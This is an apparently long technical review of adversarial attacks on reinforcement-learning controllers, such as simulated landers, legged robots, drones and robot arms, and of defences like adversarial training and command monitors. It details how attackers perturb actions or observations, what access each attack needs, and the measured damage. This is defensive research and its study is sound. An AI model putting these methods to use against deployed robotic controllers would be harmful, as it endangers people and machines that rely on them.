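The curve's slope is zero at the mean, so if an agent always sent its most likely command, the attacker couldn't use the slope to tell which way to change it. PPO agents usually avoid this problem because they draw each command at random from the curve. Tan and colleagues' published algorithm also draws a random command before it computes the gradient.

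Another problem is that the random draw sets the direction of the attack, because moving downhill always takes the action further from the mean, on whichever side it was drawn. Suppose that the lander's policy for the main engine has μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5. If the agent draws 0.3, an attacker with a step size of 3 proposes adding 0.94, but b = 0.6 limits the change, so the command becomes 0.9, which is almost full power. If the agent draws 0.1 in the same state, the attacker proposes an equal change in the other direction, the command becomes −0.5, and the engine cuts out. When the craft is low and falling fast, the first change may save it and the second may destroy it, yet both have the same surrogate value.

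Against a single Gaussian command, the attack amplifies the randomness already in the agent's choices. This can still do harm, since a well-trained agent's preferred command is usually a good one, but the attack doesn't search for the harmful side of that command.

With B = 4 and H = 5, LAS perturbed the lander's main engine more than its side engines in all but one episode. In the episode where the craft landed and then hovered, the attack on the side engines stopped after 270 steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that LAS can help identify an agent's vulnerable actuators, so that engineers know which to protect.

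Another possible explanation for the PPO agent is that the attack only found the command about which the agent was most certain. The slope depends on σ, the policy's spread, and a typical draw lies about σ from the mean, so the push on each command is roughly proportional to 1/σ. If σ is 0.2 for the main engine and 0.4 for the side engines, the main engine command receives about twice the push, regardless of how much harm this does.

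The double-DQN results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. That agent has no such probabilities, yet the main engine again took most of the attack, as did the left hip in most Bipedal Walker episodes. The double-DQN agent's surrogate is also imperfect, because the agent used normalized advantage functions to obtain continuous commands. In their standard form, these make the Q-value fall equally on both sides of the preferred command. How fast it falls does come from the rewards, though, so the agreement between the two agents is some evidence that the main engine really is the weak point. A direct test would attack each engine separately with the same budget, much as Salehi and Pattabiraman did with their drone's commands.

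### A puzzle about the projections

LAS did more damage with the ℓ2 norm across time than with ℓ1. Lee and colleagues explain that ℓ1 concentrates the attack on a few moments and lets the agent recover in between. On the lander, for example, the ℓ1 attack tended to cut the main engine, but the agent could often fire it again in time. The ℓ2 attack continued without a break, and the craft drifted too far off course to return.

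In one PPO episode, however, the ℓ1 perturbations fell to zero at step 30 and stayed there for the remaining 70 steps shown. Concentrating the attack on certain steps can't explain such a long gap, because the budget refills every few steps and the last step of a window may use whatever is left. The proposed perturbations must themselves have been close to zero.

The ℓ2 attack stayed strong throughout its episode, possibly because of its projection formula. As written in the supplement, the formula divides every proposal by its norm, even one that already fits the budget, which enlarges a tiny proposal until it uses the whole budget. If the code worked this way, the ℓ2 attack was stronger partly because it always used its full budget. The two flights also differed, so the plots alone are not enough to establish the reason.

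### A simulator that knows the future

Lee and colleagues keep the simulator synchronized with the real environment by replaying all past commands from the shared random seed at every step. A 1,000-step episode therefore requires about 500,000 steps of replay. An attacker on a real machine that takes 50 commands a second would have 20 milliseconds to compute each plan.

The shared seed synchronises the two environments, and it also means that when the attacker runs the copy ahead, the copy includes random disturbances that haven't yet happened in the real environment. In Klimov's code, the simulator draws two random numbers at every step, whether or not an engine fires, and uses them to slightly vary the position and direction of the engines' thrust. A copy with the same seed will therefore keep drawing the same numbers as the original, even when the two receive different commands.

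An attacker that shares the simulation's random seed can know its random variations in advance, which no amount of access would allow on a physical machine. On Lunar Lander this advantage is probably slight, because the variations are small and the window lasts a fraction of a second. It would matter more in an environment with large disturbances. Giving the attacker the true state but a different seed would remove the advantage and make the test closer to what an intruder faces.

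Replay can also fail when the simulation is non-deterministic. According to Gymnasium's list of changes, v3 of Lunar Lander fixed a fault of this kind, in which a reset didn't fully clear the previous episode. Lee and colleagues used an earlier version. If the fault affected their runs, it would have made the forecasts less accurate and LAS weaker.

### The convergence theorem

Lee and colleagues support the surrogate with a theorem about noisy gradient descent, treating the surrogate's gradient as the true reward's gradient plus an error ξ. Under certain conditions, repeated steps end close to a local minimum of the true reward, where small changes to the perturbation can't reduce the reward further. A much more harmful perturbation may exist elsewhere.

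The theorem requires a smooth reward and errors that are bounded, independent of each other and zero on average. According to the paper, the independence is hard to verify, and it is unclear whether the conditions hold in specific cases.

These conditions probably don't hold. A trained network's weights are fixed, so the surrogate has the same error every time the attacker evaluates it at the same state and command, and nearly the same error at nearby points. Such errors don't average out over many steps. With the Gaussian policy, the error is systematic. If more thrust is better throughout the range, the true slope is positive everywhere, but the density slopes downwards above the mean. More gradient steps from a point there take the attacker further in the wrong direction. The lander also breaks the smoothness condition, because its main engine jumps from 0 to 50% power as the command passes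 0.

### Stronger white-box attacks since 2025

MAS and LAS are still reference points. Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey lists both as attacks on the action space, along with newer methods such as AMCA, which identifies the most important agents in a team and searches for their worst joint action. Two papers from 2025 are directly relevant to the weaknesses of MAS and LAS.

The first, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, attacks teams of simulated predators chasing prey, by altering both what the agents observe and what they do. In the action phase, the attacker takes projected gradient steps to increase

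−αQ(s, a) + β‖a − a₀‖

where a₀ is the command the agent would have sent without any attack, and α and β are weights. The first term lowers the Q-value. Guo and colleagues add the second, which rewards distance from the original command, because a badly trained Q-function gives unreliable gradients. They report that the two terms together work better than either alone.

That result is relevant to the PPO experiments because descending a Gaussian density is similar to using the distance term without the Q-value. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from a combined attack on several agents at once.

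Guo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between a single-step attack and the optimal one when the Q-function is accurate to within a fixed error. But accurate values don't ensure accurate gradients. For example, an error of 0.01 · sin(1000a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10, which is enough to reverse the direction of the attack. They acknowledge that their attack is myopic, since a better attacker might give up some immediate damage to lead the agents into a trap.

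Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, tested what planning for later interference is worth. They trained two functions for each victim. One was an ordinary Q-function. The other, Q_adv, assumes that the attack continues:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations at the next step. This is a learned approximation to the optimal attack under a per-step budget. At each step, the attacker picks the perturbation that gives the lowest value of whichever function it is using.

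Nie and colleagues compared these attacks with two random ones. One drew perturbations of any size up to the limit, and the other always used the full size but chose its direction at random. The table gives the rewards of ordinary PPO and TD3 agents as a share of what they earned without an attack. (TD3 is another common training method, and Ant is a four-legged robot.)

| Agent and task | Random | Full size, random direction | Lowest Q | Lowest Q_adv |
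|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 82% | 63% | 18% | −4% |
| PPO, Walker | 99% | 92% | 58% | 31% |
| PPO, Hopper | 92% | 85% | 49% | 46% |
| TD3, Ant | 98% | 84% | 62% | 13% |
| TD3, Walker | 99% | 91% | 49% | 19% |
| TD3, Hopper | 68% | 68% | 35% | 20% |
| TD3, Half-Cheetah | 92% | 79% | 61% | 30% |

This is a cleaner test than the comparison of MAS with LAS, because every attack has the same limit at every step and cannot save unused budget for later. Perturbations in a direction chosen with a Q-function did far more harm than equally large ones in random directions. Anticipating later attacks usually increased the harm considerably, though for the PPO agent in Hopper the difference is within the margin of error. Nie and colleagues used at least ten random seeds for each method, so the results depend less on any single agent.

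The table also suggests that the PPO experiments of Lee and colleagues understate what a well-informed myopic attacker can do. Against a single Gaussian command, MAS with the density surrogate is close to a full-size push in a random direction. On Walker, the random push reduced the PPO agent's reward by 8%, while the lowest-Q attack, which is just as myopic, reduced it by 42%. Some of LAS's advantage over MAS may therefore have come from the weak surrogate that both attacks used.

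Nie and colleagues' attacks also change what the attacker needs. Before the attack, the attacker needs the training environment and many runs of the victim to learn the Q-functions. During the attack, it needs only the current state, the nominal command and write access, not a synchronised simulator. Because it computes gradients through its own Q-functions rather than the victim's network, it needs a copy of the agent that it can run, but not the agent's weights.

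## Simulation experiments with less knowledge of the agent

The standard threat model gives the attacker three capabilities, and knowledge of the network's weights is the easiest to do without. McMahan and colleagues proved in 2023 that an attacker can use trial and error in place of the weights, and experimenters had already trained attackers that way. An attacker without write access to the commands can alter the agent's observations instead. The training environment is harder to replace, because an attacker who learns by trial and error needs somewhere to practise.

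### A second agent as the attacker

In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained one reinforcement learning agent to attack another. The victim is a small robot driving to a goal, and the attacker, unlike in MAS and LAS, wants it to drive somewhere else. The victim's weights would be of limited use to the attacker, because the victim's network has learned which commands lead to its own goal and contains little information about how to reach any other.

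The attacker has a working copy of the victim and its environment (or substitutes for them), readings from the victim's inputs, outputs or both, and the ability to alter its commands. Unlike the MAS and LAS attacker, it lacks the weights, but it can still run the victim as often as it likes. At each step it observes

ŝₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, dₜ)

where sₜ is the victim's state, aₜ is the nominal command and dₜ measures how far the robot is from the attacker's goal. The attacker adds a perturbation δₜ, and the environment E computes the next state:

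sₜ₊₁ = E(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ)

Until the robot reaches the attacker's goal, the attacker's reward for each step is

‖dₜ₋₁‖ − ‖dₜ‖ − I

where I is 1 if the robot is at the victim's own goal and 0 otherwise. Reaching the attacker's goal earns 1. Moving the robot from 2.0 to 1.9 units away therefore earns 0.1, or −0.9 if the robot arrives at the victim's goal in the same step. The distance terms add up to the net progress, so the attacker gains nothing by driving the robot back and forth. The formulation has no per-step budget, so it doesn't require the perturbations to be small.

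Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues tested the attack in two simulated driving tasks, Point-Goal and Car-Goal. The Car-Goal robot has two independently driven wheels and is harder to control. They used five random seeds in each task and trained both victims and attackers with PPO for 5 million steps. Both kinds of attacker received the victim's commands and dₜ, and one kind also received the victim's state.

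Each attacker then played ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Whenever the robot reached either goal, a new pair of goals appeared, at least 0.5 units apart. The table gives the average number of goals reached per episode, with the reported spreads.

| Task | What the attacker saw | Attacker's goals reached | Victim's goals reached | Attackers that learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | State and commands | 6.22 ± 5.29 | 2.66 ± 2.90 | 2 of 5 |
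| Point-Goal | Commands | 11.12 ± 4.52 | 0.78 ± 1.08 | 4 of 5 |
| Car-Goal | State and commands | 1.46 ± 1.90 | 3.62 ± 3.36 | 1 of 5 |
| Car-Goal | Commands | 5.46 ± 5.53 | 4.74 ± 4.40 | 2 of 5 |

When nobody interfered, the victims later chosen for a defence experiment reached their own goals about 11.5 times per episode. The better Point-Goal attackers steered the robot to their goals about as often. The attackers had much less control in Car-Goal, where the robot reached the victim's goals almost as often as the attacker's. Placing the goals at least 1.5 units apart made little difference, and the attackers that saw only the commands then averaged 11.30 and 4.76.

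The paper calls these attackers "StateUnaware", but dₜ gives them some information about the robot's position. On a real machine, an attacker would have to get this information from the robot's sensors or by tracking the robot from outside.

### Why seeing less seemed to help

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues suggest that the victim's commands already contain enough information for the attack, and that the state only adds noise that hinders learning. An attacker that sees the state can ignore it, so its best possible attack is at least as good as one based on the commands alone. The gap must therefore come from training, and differences in how many attackers learned at all may account for most of it.

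In Point-Goal, seeing the state may have made attackers less likely to learn without changing how well the successful ones did. If every attacker that learned reached 13.6 goals per episode and every attacker that failed reached 1.3, two successes out of five with the state would give an average of 6.2, and four out of five without it would give 11.1. The values 13.6 and 1.3 were chosen to match the reported averages, but they also give spreads of about 6.0 and 4.9, close to the reported 5.29 and 4.52.

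Even that is uncertain with so few seeds. Six of the ten Point-Goal attackers learned. If seeing the state made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance that two or fewer of those six were attackers that could see the state.

The same calculation fails for Car-Goal, where the attackers that received only commands started learning earlier and earned much higher rewards. But training stopped at 5 million steps, possibly before the slower attackers could catch up. Longer training with more seeds would show whether receiving the state lowers the attacker's final reward or only slows its learning.

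The experiment shows that an attacker can steer a trained agent without access to the agent's weights or full sensor readings, but it doesn't show that an attacker is better off knowing less.

### Agents at their action limits

Some of the Car-Goal victims resisted much better than others. To find out why, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained 15 more victims, each with its own attacker, and counted how many of each victim's commands were at −1 or 1, the ends of the permitted range. The more often a victim used these extremes, the less reward its attacker earned. The researchers conclude that such policies are naturally robust, but warn that their on-off behaviour can wear out a machine's parts.

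Clipping, which replaces any command beyond the limit with the limit itself, could explain this finding. Suppose that commands and perturbations both range from −1 to 1. If the victim commands 0, the attacker can change this to anything from −1 to 1. If the victim commands 1, the sum lies between 0 and 2 and is clipped to between 0 and 1, so the attacker can stop the robot but can't make it reverse. A victim that always commands −1 or 1 therefore limits the attacker to half the range, even though it has learned nothing about attacks.

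The order of clipping and perturbation could make the effect stronger. The victim draws its commands from a normal distribution, which almost never produces exactly 1, so a command of 1 is probably a larger number that the software has clipped. If the software clips the command before the attacker alters it, the attacker starts from 1. If it clips only the final sum, the excess above 1 offsets some or all of the perturbation. For example, a raw command of 2.5 with a perturbation of −1 becomes 1.5, which the software clips to 1, so the attack has no effect.

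An attacker with no limit on δ could overcome this by sending −3, but it first has to learn that large perturbations work. Early in training it mostly tries small ones at random. When the victim's action is already at its limit, about half of these push it outwards and change nothing, so the attacker learns slowly.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues don't state where the clipping happens and didn't test its effect. One test would be to let the motors accept a wider range of commands while leaving the victim's policy unchanged. If the victim then lost its advantage, clipping would be the likely cause. The correlation has other possible explanations. For instance, a victim that drives at full power may reach its own goal before the attacker can divert it.

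The finding also depends on how the attacker's change combines with the command. In Tessler and colleagues' NR-MDP, which mixes the two, using the extremes would make an agent more vulnerable.

### Fixed changes to a robot's torques

The learned attacker chooses a new perturbation at every step. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, looked for a single change that would disrupt a whole walk. They multiplied the torque command for each joint i by a constant factor:

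aᵢ′ = (1 + δᵢ)aᵢ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.5, the attacker can make a joint push up to 50% harder or more weakly than the policy's output specifies. The factors are constant because they were chosen with worn or badly modelled motors in mind more than intruders. The method needs only a simulator that runs the robot and returns its reward, not the policy's weights or gradients.

The most effective of the three search methods was differential evolution, which starts from a population of random candidates. To make a new candidate, it takes the best set of factors found so far and adds a scaled difference between two others. It then mixes some of the resulting values into an existing candidate and keeps the new version if it lowers the robot's average reward. Each candidate's reward was averaged over 100 simulated walks, so testing a population of 120 once takes 12,000 walks.

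The attacks targeted PPO agents controlling two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant with eight joints and the two-legged Humanoid with 17 joints. Ant's reward fell sharply when ε was 0.3 or higher. At ε = 0.5, the strongest attack left one leg almost unchanged and increased the torque in the other three by 33% to 49%, which unbalanced the robot and tended to make it fall.

Ant's reward function also penalises the square of the torques. If all eight joints normally used equal torque, these factors would raise the penalty by about 79% even if the robot kept walking. Some of the lost reward may therefore come from this penalty rather than from falls.

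Humanoid's reward hardly changed at any attack strength. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it had learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training, or that joint torques affect its walk less because fewer feet touch the ground. Differential evolution did no better on Humanoid than random guessing, which could mean either that the robot is robust or that the search failed to find harmful factors for its 17 joints. Even a perfect search would only show that Humanoid resists constant factors, and an attack that changes from step to step might still succeed.

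The same group later used this search to compare agents that learn by acting with agents that learn only from recorded data (offline reinforcement learning). *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) tested three training methods of each type, with ε = 0.5 for Ant and 0.3 for the other robots. The random perturbations stayed constant within an episode and had the same limits as the searched ones, so the gap between the two columns shows how much the attacker gained from the simulator. The rewards are averages over the three methods.

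| Robot | How the agents learned | No perturbation | Random | Found by search | Share left after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Recorded data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper | Acting | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 | 14% |
| Half-Cheetah | Recorded data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 | 6% |
| Half-Cheetah | Acting | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 | 58% |
| Ant | Recorded data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 | Below zero |
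| Ant | Acting | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 | 25% |

Every group kept at least 64% of its normal reward under random factors, so most of the damage came from choosing the right factors. On Half-Cheetah and Ant, the agents trained on recorded data were much more vulnerable. Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to the agents' training, which keeps them close to the recorded actions and gives them no practice at correcting errors.

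The recordings in the table came from expert agents. When the agents learned from recordings of less skilled agents, their normal reward on Half-Cheetah fell to 5,536, but their reward under attack was 3,281, more than five times that of the expert-trained agents. The recordings of less skilled agents covered a wider range of situations, which may have prepared the agents better for altered commands. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto retrained such agents using perturbations found by the same search.

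An attacker using these factors doesn't need to track the robot's state or compute anything during the attack. An intruder might achieve the same effect by changing one calibration setting per joint. The attacker needs a simulator and a working copy of the agent only for the search beforehand.

### Reaching the actions through the observations

Two papers from 2026 describe observation attacks, in which the attacker can alter the agent's inputs instead of its actions. Neither attacker has the agent's weights, and each has a different substitute for them.

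In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack agents trained to earn reward while obeying safety rules, such as a speed limit. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment that matches the victim's task, but can't send the victim test inputs.

The attacker first trains its own agent in that environment, together with a network that scores situations. The scoring network learns to give −1 to situations from the recordings and +1 to those the attacker's agent reaches, so a high score marks situations that a safe agent avoids. The attacker also learns from the recordings to predict the next observation after any action.

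At each step of the attack, the attacker tests a false observation on its own agent, predicts where that agent's response would lead, and scores the result. It improves the false observation with 25 gradient steps and then sends it to the victim. This works if the victim reacts roughly as the attacker's agent does.

In CarRun, a simulated driving task with 300-step episodes, the attack raised the number of steps with a safety violation from 0.10 to 256.62 per episode at the largest perturbation size. Across five tasks with three perturbation sizes each, the attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of 15 cases. Fan and colleagues also tried recordings of a different agent trained for the same task, and these led to about as much damage as the victim's own recordings (median ratio 1.03).

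They also tried the attack on a small physical robot on an indoor track, altering the encoded camera image and speed readings inside its software. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of five under random noise and none of 20 without an attack. When they also gave the attacker the victim's gradients, the robot left the track in all five runs. The share of steps that broke a limit or were lost after leaving the track rose from 65% to 82%, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). For a simpler attack, which only tries to change the victim's action as much as possible, the gradients raised this share from 35% to 84%. Knowing the weights therefore matters less to an attacker with a good idea of which situations are dangerous.

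In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) assume that the attacker can query the deployed model but does not have its weights. They attack world-action models, which control robot arms from camera images and learn to predict both actions and how the scene will change. These models don't learn by maximising a reward, but they face the same kind of attack as a reinforcement learning agent.

The attacker intercepts the camera image, adds a small random pattern to one copy, and subtracts the same pattern from another. It sends both copies to the model and compares the planned actions. It uses the difference to determine which way to change the image to move the actions further from the original plan. The attacker repeats this eight times for each decision, which takes 17 queries, including one for the unaltered image. No pixel changes by more than about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

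On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated manipulation tasks, the attack cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. On RoboTwin, another set of tasks, the success rate of the same type of model fell only from 92.1% to 84.4%.

Much of the damage on LIBERO may not require queries. For a model that predicts images and actions together, the success rate was 98.1% without an attack, 71.0% with random noise of the same size, and 61.5% under BadWAM. An attacker with access to gradients reduced it to 49.2%. Gradient access probably helps more than this result shows, because that attacker computed one perturbation at the start of each episode, while BadWAM computed a new one for every decision.

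Speed is another obstacle. The prototype took about 2.6 seconds per decision with one perturbed query and nearly 29 seconds with 32, although some of that time went to collecting statistics. A real robot would have to wait for the attacker. However, perturbations computed on one model also worked on a related one, whose success rate was 64.1%, compared with 61.5% under a direct attack. Li and colleagues didn't test on physical robots because they couldn't predict what a robot under attack would do.

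### Access used by each attack

An attacker without the victim's weights can use trial runs, recordings or queries instead, but each of these still reveals how the victim, or an agent like it, behaves. Even the opposing player in Jiang and colleagues' attack trains a model of the victim's choices by watching it play. Of the attacks in the table, only the drone bias uses no information about the victim, and it doesn't adapt to the victim.

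| Attack | What the attacker alters | Training environment | Network weights | Other access before the attack | What the attacker observes during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS | Commands | No | Yes | None | State and command |
| LAS | Commands | Yes | Yes | None | State and command |
| Nie and colleagues' learned Q-functions | Commands | Yes | No | Many runs of the victim | State and command |
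| Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues' second agent | Commands | Yes | No | Many runs of the victim | Command and distance to the attacker's goal |
| Otomo and colleagues' torque factors | Commands | Yes | No | Many runs of the victim, scored by reward | Nothing |
| Salehi and Pattabiraman's drone bias | Commands | No | No | None | Nothing |
| Fan and colleagues' false observations | Observations | Yes | No | 20 recorded episodes of a safe agent | Observation |
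| BadWAM | Camera images | No | No | None | Image, and the model's answers to 17 queries per decision |
| Jiang and colleagues' opponent | Only its own moves | Yes | No | Many games against the victim | Both players' observations |

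## Experiments with defended agents

Most of the agents in the attacks described so far had no protection except their own feedback. The 2019 threat model of Lee and colleagues specifies such a victim. This is a good starting point because a crash under attack then shows how much interference the policy itself can tolerate. A good monitor between the policy and the engines could hide a fragile policy, since the result would depend on both.

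The policy also has to work well before anyone attacks it. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, who taught a second agent to steer a robot to the wrong goal, first trained their victims until the reward was high and steady, so that they could attribute later failures to the attack. The victim should also run in a closed loop, because an attack that works only on a fixed list of commands might fail against any controller that corrects its errors.

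An undefended agent also serves as a common baseline for comparing defences. A defence's benefit is the difference between the defended and undefended agents' scores under the same attack. Comparing their scores without an attack shows any performance lost to the defence. Evaluating one defence therefore requires four scores.

### What an undefended victim can't show

An attack on an unprotected policy doesn't measure the risk to a complete machine, which may also have command limits, monitors that detect problems and a simple backup controller. In the first section's example, alternating pushes of 0.1 make the overcorrecting cart's swings grow towards 0.5. If an engineer adds a fallback that stops the cart as soon as it is more than 0.3 from its mark, the cart passes that limit on the fifth push and stops. An experiment on the undefended cart would therefore overstate how far an attacker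 can move the defended one.

However, the attacker has stopped the cart with five small pushes, which may be all they wanted. Stopping a cart is usually harmless, but a drone falls if it cuts its motors. Salehi and Pattabiraman raise a similar objection to defences that only detect an attack and then make the drone halt or land. An experiment without a safety system leaves out any harm the attacker can do by triggering one, so it can also understate the risk.

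Tan and colleagues borrow a distinction from control engineering between robust and resilient controllers. A robust controller keeps working well during a disturbance that stays within certain bounds. A resilient controller loses performance under attack, then recovers to a reduced but acceptable level. Tan and colleagues aimed for robustness because deep reinforcement learning agents tend to go far off course once they enter a bad trajectory, which may make recovery impractical.

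### Training with an adversary

The usual way to make a policy robust is adversarial training. Tan and colleagues write the aim as

max E[ min R(s, a + δ) ]

where the maximum is over the policy's weights and the minimum is over the perturbations that the budget allows. During training, an adversary alters the agent's actions, the agent receives the resulting rewards, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) lists three sources of perturbations for such training: gradients, a bounded set of permitted changes, and a second policy that acts as the adversary.

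Tessler and colleagues trained a second policy as an adversary by adding a network to DDPG, a training method for continuous actions. They built one version for the PR-MDP, where the adversary occasionally takes over, and one for the NR-MDP, where its action is always mixed with the agent's. They chose the settings on the simulated robot Hopper, after trying adversary weights from 0.01 to 0.2, and then used a weight of α = 0.1 on other simulated robots.

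In most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, even without disturbances at test time. But the tests replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or changed the robot's mass, and no attacker chose the changes. Since random perturbations do much less harm than well-chosen ones of the same size, these results are weak evidence that the agents are secure against attackers.

The PR-MDP version also did worse than ordinary DDPG at balancing a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings from Hopper may not suit this task, or that an adversary with too much control prevents the agent from ever balancing the pole. In theory, it should not matter in the PR-MDP whether the agent or the adversary gets more training updates, but in another experiment the agent did worse when the adversary got more. The agent also had fewer updates in that experiment, which may explain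 the drop.

### A hardened lander

Tan and colleagues trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander while the myopic attack, MAS, altered every action. The per-step budget was 1, which is half of one engine's range. They trained seven agents for each of two norms, for 15,000 episodes each, and report all four scores needed for a comparison:

| Agent | No attack | MAS attack, ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 ± 0.74 | 0.74 ± 1.33 |
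| Hardened | 2.21 ± 0.54 | 2.39 ± 0.47 |

On this measure, hardening against the ℓ1 attack removed the damage from the attack without reducing performance in normal flight. The ℓ2 attack, which spreads the perturbation more evenly over the two engine commands, was harder to train against. Rewards levelled off after about 9,000 episodes instead of 4,500, and the hardened agents scored only 1.74 without an attack.

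The attacker computed its gradients from the hardened policy, so it had up-to-date knowledge of its victim. But its surrogate was still weak, so the agents trained against large perturbations in nearly random directions and were tested against the same kind. An attacker that used a Q-function to find the harmful direction might have done more damage.

The lander's engine thresholds may also have helped. A perturbation of at most 1 can't turn the main engine on when the agent commands −1, and the attacker has to use the whole budget on that engine to turn it off when the agent commands 1. An agent could therefore resist much of this attack by sending only extreme commands to the main engine. This would not work on a motor whose power varies smoothly with the command.

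### Three ways to train against a learned attacker

Extreme commands also featured in the defence that Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues tried against their learned attacker. They compared three training schemes:

- The agent and the attacker both start untrained and learn together.
- A new agent learns the task while an already trained attacker interferes.
- An already trained agent continues its training while a trained attacker interferes.

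Only continued training of a trained agent worked. When the agent and the attacker learn together, each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve, so training may never settle. A new agent facing a trained attacker probably seldom reaches its goal, so it has little success to learn from.

The table shows the average number of goals reached per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

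| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goals, under attack | 10.82 | 6.04 |
| Agent's own goals, under attack | 0.96 | 5.72 |
| Agent's own goals, no attack | 11.5 | 9.44 |

The attacker's successes fell by 44%, while the agent lost 18% of its normal performance. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues don't say which driving task these figures come from. The figures resemble the earlier results for Point-Goal, but they could also have come from Car-Goal agents, because the experiment used only agents that were vulnerable to begin with.

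Three of the five agents learned to resist the attack and two didn't, a split that the averages don't show. Assuming the attacker still reached 10.82 goals against each of the two that didn't, it reached about 2.9 against each of the others. Hardening an agent may therefore help a great deal or not at all, so developers need to test each agent afterwards. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues suspect that the attack was too strong for the two unsuccessful agents to learn from, and propose increasing its strength gradually.

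The three successful agents sent extreme commands much more often after hardening, which fits the earlier finding that agents that do this resist this attacker. Hardening therefore carries the same risk of extra wear.

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues then trained new attackers against the hardened agents. This is a better test than reusing the old attackers, which might fail only because the agents now behave differently. The new attackers made little progress against the three successful agents but learned to beat the other two.

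### Planning for later attacks

Nie and colleagues hardened their agents without a separate adversary network. While the agent trains, it learns an ordinary Q-function and also Q_adv, which assumes that an attacker will alter every later action. For agents trained with TD3, the policy then maximises

ωQ(s, a) + (1 − ω)Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

where a is the policy's command, δ* is the worst perturbation within the budget according to Q_adv, and ω is a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The Q term rewards good normal performance and the Q_adv term rewards robustness. Sometimes the two terms pull the policy's weights in opposing directions. The algorithm then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, and without this step the agents scored lower both with and without attacks.

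In a simple maze, an ordinary TD3 agent moved a ball along the shortest path, close to the walls, where a small perturbation could cause a collision. The hardened agent kept the ball away from the walls. The optimal defence on McMahan and colleagues' lava grid also relied on a safer route.

In the main tests, commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the attacker could change each one by 0.15 on Ant and 0.2 on the other three robots. Nie and colleagues trained a new Q_adv against each finished policy, so the attack was fitted to each defence. Each table cell gives the reward without an attack, then the reward under this attack, the strongest they tried.

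| Robot | Ordinary TD3 | TD3 with random noise in training | Tessler and colleagues' method | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 5,330 → 2,130 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 → 740 | 3,830 → 1,064 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,887 → 778 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| Half-Cheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 11,167 → 2,902 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

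The paper's method had the highest score in every comparison, but the hardened agents still lost 54% to 75% of their reward under attack. The improvement over ordinary TD3 was large only on Ant. On Half-Cheetah it was within the margin of error, and the hardened agent lost a slightly larger share of its reward than the ordinary one. Training with random noise alone achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on Ant.

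The defence worked much better against the myopic attack that minimises the ordinary Q-value. On Walker, the hardened agent kept 85% of its reward under that attack, compared with 49% for the ordinary agent. A test with only a myopic attacker would have made the defence look much stronger than it is. The results also depend on the training algorithm. When Nie and colleagues applied their idea to PPO, the hardened Hopper agent scored 2,575 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,473 for the ordinary agent.

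The poor scores for Tessler and colleagues' method conflict with their finding that it usually improved normal performance. Nie and colleagues tuned their own method for each task, but ran the older method with the settings its paper recommended, which had been chosen on Hopper. That may be why the older method nearly matched ordinary TD3 on Hopper without an attack but scored so badly on Ant and Half-Cheetah. Its agents resisted the myopic attack well on Walker, where they kept 91% of their normal reward, although that reward was lower to begin with.

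A hardened policy also depends on the attacker staying within the budget used in training, which an intruder who can write any value to the actuators need not do. On Walker, Nie and colleagues tested agents that had trained with a budget of 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, the strongest attack reduced the score from a normal 4,725 to 4,099. At 0.4, it reduced the score to 351, which was still more than the ordinary agent's 95 but far too little to walk properly.

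### ASGARD: correcting commands in flight

Salehi and Pattabiraman argue that adversarial training does not stop altered commands from reaching a deployed machine's actuators, however well the policy has learned to cope with them. Their system, ASGARD, adds a small neural network, called the monitor, between the policy and the actuators of a simulated quadcopter. The monitor is meant to restore the command that the policy chose.

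Training has two phases. In the first, a network called the encoder receives information that a real drone wouldn't have, such as which command the attacker is altering, by how much and for how long. The encoder compresses this, along with the drone's position, orientation and velocities, into 15 numbers. The policy computes its four commands from these numbers, and another network uses them to predict the state the drone would reach next without an attack.

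The simulator then alters the commands at some steps. The monitor receives the 15 numbers, the predicted state and the possibly altered commands, and learns to output the commands that the policy sent. The monitor's output controls the drone, so the policy's training includes steps where the monitor outputs the wrong commands.

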